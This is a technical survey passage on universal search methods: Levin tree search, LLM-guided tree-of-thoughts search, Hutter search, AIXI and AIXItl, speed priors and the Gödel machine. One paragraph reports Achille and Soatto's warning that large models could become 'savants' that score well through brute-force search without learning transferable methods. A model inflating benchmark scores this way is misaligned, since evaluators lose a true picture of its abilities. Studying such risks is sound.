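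The choice of instructions mattered even more. Without the easier tasks, a week's search solved no more than 3 disks. But Schmidhuber calculates that if the language had contained only seven well-chosen instructions, all equally likely, the essential code would have had a probability of 1.2 × 10^-6, and OOPS could have solved 10 disks within an hour without any training. Choosing the instructions in hindsight would have raised the probability by a factor of about 27 million, compared with 2,000 for learning. I think the experiment proves that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence that OOPS could succeed without a designer who knows roughly what the solution looks like.

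### Levin tree search

A neural network can supply a bias that would be hard to set by hand. In many puzzles, a solution is a sequence of moves, and all possible sequences form a tree. Each node n represents the sequence of moves that leads to it. A *policy* assigns a probability to every move at every node, and π(n) is the product of the probabilities along the path from the root to n. Let d(n) be the number of nodes on that path, including the root and n.

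Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search, which always expands the node with the lowest

d(n) / π(n).

Expanding a node means visiting it and adding its possible next moves to the list of candidates. Depth corresponds to running time, and π(n) corresponds to P(p). Always expanding the most probable node first would not be enough. If a branch of probability 1/2 continues forever with only one possible move at each step, all its nodes keep the probability 1/2. The search would follow this branch forever and never reach a solution of probability 1/4 elsewhere.

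With the depth included, the number of expansions is at most the lowest value of d(n)/π(n) among all solutions.

- The cost d/π never falls along a path, since the depth rises and the probability cannot. The search therefore expands nodes in order of cost, and every node it has expanded when it reaches a solution has a cost of at most c.
- These nodes form a tree, and each of them lies on the path to some leaf of that tree. The path to a leaf n contains d(n) nodes, so the total number of nodes is at most the sum of d(n) over the leaves.
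- Each leaf has d(n) ≤ c · π(n). No leaf lies below another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the total is at most c.

The last step uses the Kraft inequality again. For a solution ten moves deep, if the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, the bound is 11 / 0.9^10, or about 32 expansions. If it gives four possible moves at each step equal probability, the bound is 11 · 4^10, or about 11.5 million.

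Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get them stuck. The policy came from a neural network that solved about 65% of levels in a single attempt without search. With this policy, Levin tree search solved all 1,000 levels. With a uniform policy and a limit of 100,000 expansions per level, it solved 88 levels.

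LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner, also solved every level, with 3.15 million expansions in total compared with 6.6 million for Levin tree search. Two levels account for this gap. On the other 998, Levin tree search used fewer expansions, about 2.7 million to LAMA's 3.1 million. Mixing 1% of random choice into the policy reduced Levin tree search's total to 5.0 million, because the search recovered faster where the network had given high probability to wrong moves. These totals exclude the 3.5 billion steps used to train the network, while LAMA needs no training.

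The bound uses only the best solution, which is a drawback when a problem has many solutions. If half of all sequences of a certain length are solutions, sampling moves at random from the policy finds one almost immediately, while Levin tree search may first expand every shorter sequence. This drawback hardly mattered in Sokoban, since the sampling methods solved at most about 90% of the levels.

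### Restarting the search from promising nodes

Levin tree search multiplies probabilities along the whole path from the root, so a long solution takes many node visits to find even if the search has clearly made progress. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) gives the example of a tree with two branches at every node and a solution 100 levels down. The tree has 1,000 marked nodes halfway down, and the solution lies below one of them. With a uniform policy, Levin tree search needs at least 2^99 visits in the worst case. Finding all the marked nodes first and then searching below each takes about 2^61 visits.

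√LTS (pronounced "root-LTS") in effect starts a new Levin tree search at every node it visits. A rule called the *rerooter* gives each node a weight, and the searches share the time in proportion to these weights. To bound the total number of visits, one can split the path to the solution into stages. Each stage's value is the bound on visits for a Levin tree search from its first node to its last, divided by the first node's share of the total weight. The total number of visits is at most the largest of these values. This holds for every way of splitting the path, so the tightest bound comes from the split whose largest value is smallest.

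In the best case, q good starting points reduce a search of T steps to about q times the q-th root of T. With four, a trillion steps become roughly 4,000, apart from a constant factor. But the gain disappears if misleading marks are as common as branches. With infinitely many marks of equal weight, the search may never find the solution. Orseau and colleagues fix this by dividing each new weight by the sum of all weights so far, which makes the search slower than plain Levin tree search by at most a logarithmic factor.

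They left open where the weights should come from. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to set them. The first groups the visited positions into clusters of closely connected ones and favours small clusters, so that the search spends more effort on a newly discovered room. The second favours positions that a neural network estimates to be close to the goal. The third adds the two weights. The table gives the average number of expansions on test problems after training. It includes Weighted A*, a standard method that uses distance estimates but no policy, for comparison.

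| Puzzle | Levin tree search | Clusters | Distance | Both | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds, find the exit) | 195,451 | 131 | 92 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (make tools from materials) | 306,224 | 8,803 | 2,515 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 2,579 | 2,627 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 84 | 55 | 56 | 180,381 |

Every method solved all the test problems, except that plain Levin tree search solved only 10 of 100 in BoulderDash. The combined weights did better than plain search on all four puzzles, but in Sokoban the margin was small, and either kind of weight alone did worse than plain search. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban positions do not form clear clusters. Each method trained its own networks, and some did not finish training within the time limit, so the largest gaps reflect faster learning as well as better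 search.

### Language models as the bias

A language model gives a probability to every continuation of a text, so it can act as a policy without further training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to trees in which each move is a "thought", a short piece of reasoning. At each node the model samples up to three next thoughts, and the search uses the model's probabilities to choose which node to expand next. The main comparison is with depth-first search, which follows the most promising line to its end before backing up. In two of the three domains, depth-first search also needs the model to judge each thought, which uses part of the budget.

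They compared the methods under a fixed budget of model queries, using four small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The domains were stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting five numbers. The budget was large enough for depth-first search to reach an answer on every problem. Levin tree search matched or beat the accuracy of depth-first search in every case. The largest gain was in logical deduction with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 70.4%. The same model scored 47% on sorting with either method. On the longest block problems, it scored 6.5% with Levin tree search and zero with depth-first search.

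These searches have no verifier and stop at the first final answer. The bound still limits the number of expansions before the search reaches an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto keep the verifier and study how much training can help. They measure time as in Levin tree search, dividing the length of a chain of reasoning by its probability. Length alone would be misleading, because a model that guesses k bits of an answer can shorten its reasoning by a factor of 2^k but then succeeds only once in 2^k attempts, so the ratio stays the same. They prove that, by this measure, a language model inside a suitable search procedure can match the guarantee of universal search. Repeatedly sampling complete answers is not such a procedure, because a single sample can run arbitrarily long.

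Their main theorem concerns the largest speed-up that training on a dataset D can give in finding a solution h:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

Here I(h : D) is the *algorithmic mutual information*, which is K(h) − K(h|D) up to small terms. It is the number of bits by which having D shortens the description of h. Twenty shared bits allow a speed-up of about a million. In Schmidhuber's experiment, the factor of 2,000 corresponds to about 11 bits that the Hanoi solver shared with the earlier tasks. The theorem gives the best possible speed-up, but does not guarantee that any particular training method achieves it. This speed-up cannot be calculated in general because K is uncomputable.

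A second theorem bounds the logarithm of the speed-up above by K(q), where q is the process that generated the data and the tasks. If that process is very simple, little can be learned that would save time. This runs against the usual view that learning depends on simple regularities. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that complicated data are always useful.

Both theorems rely on the verifier. A system with a verifier and unlimited time needs no learning, because it can try every candidate until one passes. Achille and Soatto warn that larger models with more computing power could increasingly rely on such brute-force search and become "savants", which score well without acquiring methods that transfer to new tasks. A benchmark that reports only accuracy cannot detect this, so they propose measuring success per unit of time or computation.

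## Hutter search and computable approximations to AIXI

Universal search, OOPS and their relatives guarantee a correct answer only when a fast verifier can check it. *Hutter search*, which Marcus Hutter published in 2002, works without a verifier. It starts from a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program p* that computes the right answer, and looks for proofs that other programs compute the same answer faster. The output of such a program doesn't need checking because the program provably agrees with p* on every input.

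### Three processes

Hutter runs three processes side by side.

- **Process A** gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a fixed logical system. Whenever a proof establishes that a program p always gives the same output as p* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on input x, A adds p and its time bound t_p to a list.
- **Process B** gets 10% of the time and calculates the bounds on the list for the current x. Each bound is itself a small program, so B divides its time as universal search does, giving each pair the fraction 2^-(l(p) + l(t_p)). It remembers the program with the lowest bound so far.
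- **Process C** gets 80% of the time. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time with whichever program is then the best. Until B has found something better, that program is p* itself. When a run finishes, C prints the answer and stops all three processes.

For every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

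Here t_p(x) is the bound on p's running time, and time_{t_p}(x) is the time it takes to calculate that bound. The numbers d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. If the bound is t steps, the first run that is long enough has at most 2t steps, and all runs up to and including it take at most 4t. Since C gets 80% of the machine's time, these runs finish within 4t / 0.8 = 5t steps. Giving C a larger share lowers the factor towards 4 but increases d_p and c_p.

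The exponential cost of universal search is still there, in the two constants. Hutter calculates that

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)),

which is about 6 × 10^61 if p and t_p have 100 bits each. The constant c_p is the cost of finding the proof and grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. It is larger still, because the last line of the proof contains both p and t_p.

For comparison, universal search is slower than a 100-bit program by a factor of up to 4 · 2^100, or about 5 × 10^30. Judging by the two bounds, Hutter search would be faster than universal search only on inputs where p needs more than 10^31 steps, even if c_p were zero. However, the proofs do not depend on x, so process A can keep its list from one input to the next and incur c_p only once.

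### Matrix multiplication and the limits of proof

Hutter applies this to matrix multiplication, where slow checking limits universal search. For two n × n matrices, the school method takes about 2n³ steps and can serve as p*. Volker Strassen's method takes c · n^2.81 steps for some constant c, and calculating this bound takes about (log n)² steps. Hutter search therefore needs at most 5c · n^2.81 steps plus lower-order terms, without being given Strassen's method. If a provably correct method exists that takes d · n² log n steps for some constant d, Hutter search already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large matrices.

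Hutter chose matrix multiplication because checking a product seems to require multiplying the matrices again. But Rūsiņš Freivalds's randomized check from the 1970s multiplies both sides of AB = C by a random vector and compares the results. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² steps and catches a wrong product at least half the time, so repeating it makes an error very unlikely. Universal search can therefore be used here too if a small risk of error is acceptable.

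The factor of 5 also requires a time bound that is quick to calculate. If none is known, one can use the running time of p as the bound and calculate it by running p and counting steps. The term time_{t_p}(x) is then as large as the running time, so the overall factor becomes 5 + d_p, where d_p is an enormous constant.

Blum's speed-up theorem shows that for some problems, every program has an alternative that is faster by more than any constant factor on all but finitely many inputs, so there is no fastest program. This does not contradict Hutter search's guarantee, which covers only programs that have a proof of correctness. On such a problem, some program is faster than Hutter search itself by more than any constant factor, so the logical system contains no proof of that program's correctness.

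In Blum's problems, the faster programs keep getting longer. This growth is unnecessary when programs can be proved equivalent to p*. If the shortest program provably equivalent to p* is used as the specification for Hutter search, the result is only a fixed number of bits longer than that program and has the same speed guarantee. Hutter search itself can never appear on process A's list, as Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter. A formal proof of its correctness would also prove that the logical system is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

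### AIXI

Hutter search still needs a precise specification, and an agent in an unknown environment has none. AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent for this case. At step k it takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. It chooses

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m).

Here m is the agent's last time step. Each Σ sums over the possible next percepts, each max picks the best later action, and arg max returns the action with the highest total. The factor ξ is the sum of 2^-l(q) over all programs q, each a possible environment, that print the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. A 10-bit environment has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one as long as both match every percept so far. An environment is excluded once it prints a wrong percept.

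The order of the operations matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the formula with the sum over environments before the later maximisations. An agent following this version would plan its later actions separately for each environment, as if it were about to learn which one is real, and would undervalue actions that help it find out.

No program can compute the mixture ξ exactly, because some programs q run forever without printing the next percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to other goals, and they also have to keep these programs in the mixture.

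One can approximate ξ from below by running more programs for longer. Hutter originally wrote that such a procedure eventually settles on AIXI's action, although nobody can tell when it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it may never settle, for example because the estimated ranking of two actions with exactly the same value can keep switching forever. The paper also proves that a procedure of this kind does settle for an agent that accepts any action whose value is within a fixed small margin of the best.

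### AIXItl

Hutter presents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. It chooses among programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and a *claim*, a lower bound on the future reward expected from following that program, with the expectation weighted by ξ as in AIXI. AIXItl takes the action of the program with the highest claim. A program that always claimed the maximum would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overclaim.

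1. Before the first decision, go through all strings of a fixed length l_P and check which of them are proofs that some program never overclaims. Keep those programs that have at most l bits.
2. At each decision, run every program on the list with the full history. If one takes more than t steps, set its claim to 0.
3. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and go back to step 2.

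Proofs of this kind exist even though the true expected reward is uncomputable. An approximation from below never exceeds the true value, so if a program runs one for a fixed number of steps and prints the result, that result is provably not an overestimate.

AIXItl takes on the order of t · 2^l time for each decision. If l is 100 bits and a candidate needs one second, a single decision takes about 10^30 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years. The set-up adds about l_P² · 2^l_P steps, which is usually much more than a decision takes, since a proof about a program is longer than the program. Hutter illustrates this with RSA encryption, which an attacker can break by factoring a large number. In theory, AIXItl could find the factors during a long enough set-up, but no practical set-up time would suffice.

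Hutter proves that AIXItl is at least as "effectively intelligent" as any program within the three limits. This ordering compares the rewards that programs can justify claiming, not the rewards they earn, and AIXItl ranks highest because it always adopts the highest justified claim. An excellent chess program that cannot justify its moves with a proof gets no credit for them. Switching between programs can even lose reward. If one program would earn 0.9 but can justify only 0.5, while another would earn 0.6 and can justify all of it, AIXItl follows the second. Hutter also concedes that a program may have to continue another program's strategy, which is as awkward as taking over a chess game halfway through.

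*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, shows that the proof requirement can disable AIXItl completely. Leike constructs a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic while it runs each environment. If it found one, it would print an impossibly high value and invalidate every claim. Arithmetic is presumably consistent, so the machine never finds a contradiction and behaves like an ordinary one. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program passes the test and the list stays empty for every choice of l, t and l_P.

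Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". An alternative is to run the approximation to near-optimal AIXI for as long as the budget allows, then use its current answer. This method is also computable, and it converges to AIXI as the budget grows, whereas Leike says AIXItl does not. Hutter search could speed up this method.

### Universal machines that mislead AIXI

Whether AIXI is an ideal agent depends on the choice of universal machine. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence, the expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. This is true by definition if AIXI and the measure use the same machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

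Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, however poor, there is a universal machine on which AIXI gives high probability to environments that never give reward again after the first departure from that policy. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from it, so it never discovers that departing would not end its rewards. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample to the conjecture that AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) attributes to earlier theorists.

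The dogmatic machine need not differ much from a normal one. If ε is a thousandth of the maximum reward, it needs only about ten more bits to describe ordinary environments. Ten extra bits make universal search about a thousand times slower, but it still finds the answer. AIXI may never recover from them, because its early actions determine what it can learn.

Extra exploration can help an agent approach optimal behaviour. Leike's thesis proves this for an agent that regularly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. However, "optimal" here means the best possible from wherever exploration has left the agent, which may be a trap it cannot escape.

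### The Gödel machine

Hutter's methods improve the solution but not the search for proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its proof searcher. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal. It rewrites its code only after proving that switching now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. The initial proof searcher applies universal search to programs that print proofs, so it can find a long but regular proof sooner than Hutter's process A, which must first check all shorter proofs. If the first rewrite leaves this searcher in place, it may use OOPS to reuse earlier proof methods in its remaining proof tasks. In principle the machine can reduce even constants such as d_p, but it must ignore any improvement that it cannot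 prove useful.

### The speed prior

Another way to obtain a computable predictor is to change the weights 2^-l(p), so that slow programs count for less. Schmidhuber's *speed prior* of 2002 does this. It gives each string a probability based on the phases of universal search in which programs print it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program p that prints the string in t steps contributes 2^(-2l(p)) / t. They also introduce a variant, S_Kt, in which it contributes

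2^-l(p) / t = 2^-(l(p) + log₂ t).

The exponent is the sum that Kt minimizes, so the largest contribution to S_Kt(x) is 2^-Kt(x). *Algorithmic Information Theory* says that the speed prior relates to Kt as Solomonoff's 2^-l(p) weighting relates to Kolmogorov complexity. Strictly, this is true of S_Kt but not of the original speed prior, which counts length twice.

The difference can reverse a prediction. Suppose a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps and a 14-bit program that needs 20 steps both fit the data but predict different next symbols. Solomonoff's weights favour the shorter program by 16 to 1, while S_Kt favours the faster one by about 3 to 1. Schmidhuber's prior favours the shorter one by about 5 to 1.

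In S_Kt, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. (This counts a string and its continuations once.) Filan and colleagues compare the two priors on how well they predict and how long they take to compute:

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute, worst case | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute on a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |
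| Errors in n predictions on such a sequence | order log n | order log n |
| Extra errors on random data from an easily computed distribution | no useful bound known | order √(n log n) |

The times are upper bounds for approximations of any fixed accuracy, and "extra" means compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution. S_Kt takes longer to compute than Schmidhuber's prior because the contributions of long programs to its sum shrink more slowly. After k phases of the search, the missing part is at most 2^-k for Schmidhuber's prior and at most 2/(k + 1) for S_Kt.

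Neither prior is computable in polynomial time in general, and the proof relies on how well they predict. If a polynomial-time algorithm could compute one of them, a program could use it to print, at every step, the symbol to which the prior gives lower probability. This sequence would take polynomial time to print, so the prior should make only about log n errors on its first n symbols, but it would predict every symbol wrongly.

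For random data, the double penalty on length makes the bound for Schmidhuber's prior too weak to be useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that no good bound holds in this case, but they left the question open.

### Approximations that run

The best-known working approximation to AIXI is MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) still cites it as its example of a practical version. MC-AIXI-CTW does not use Levin search, enumerate programs, or look for proofs.

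MC-AIXI-CTW considers only *context trees* instead of all programs. A context tree predicts the next bit from a limited number of preceding bits. Context-tree weighting computes the exact weighted average of the predictions of all such trees up to a chosen depth, giving simpler trees more weight, and the work per bit grows only in proportion to that depth. For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and spends more samples on promising actions, so it need not evaluate every branch of AIXI's formula.

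The agent learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it sees only part of the maze. Like AIXI, it prefers simple explanations, but it is not universal. For example, a short program can describe an environment in which rewards depend on whether the step number is prime, but no context tree of limited depth can represent that rule.
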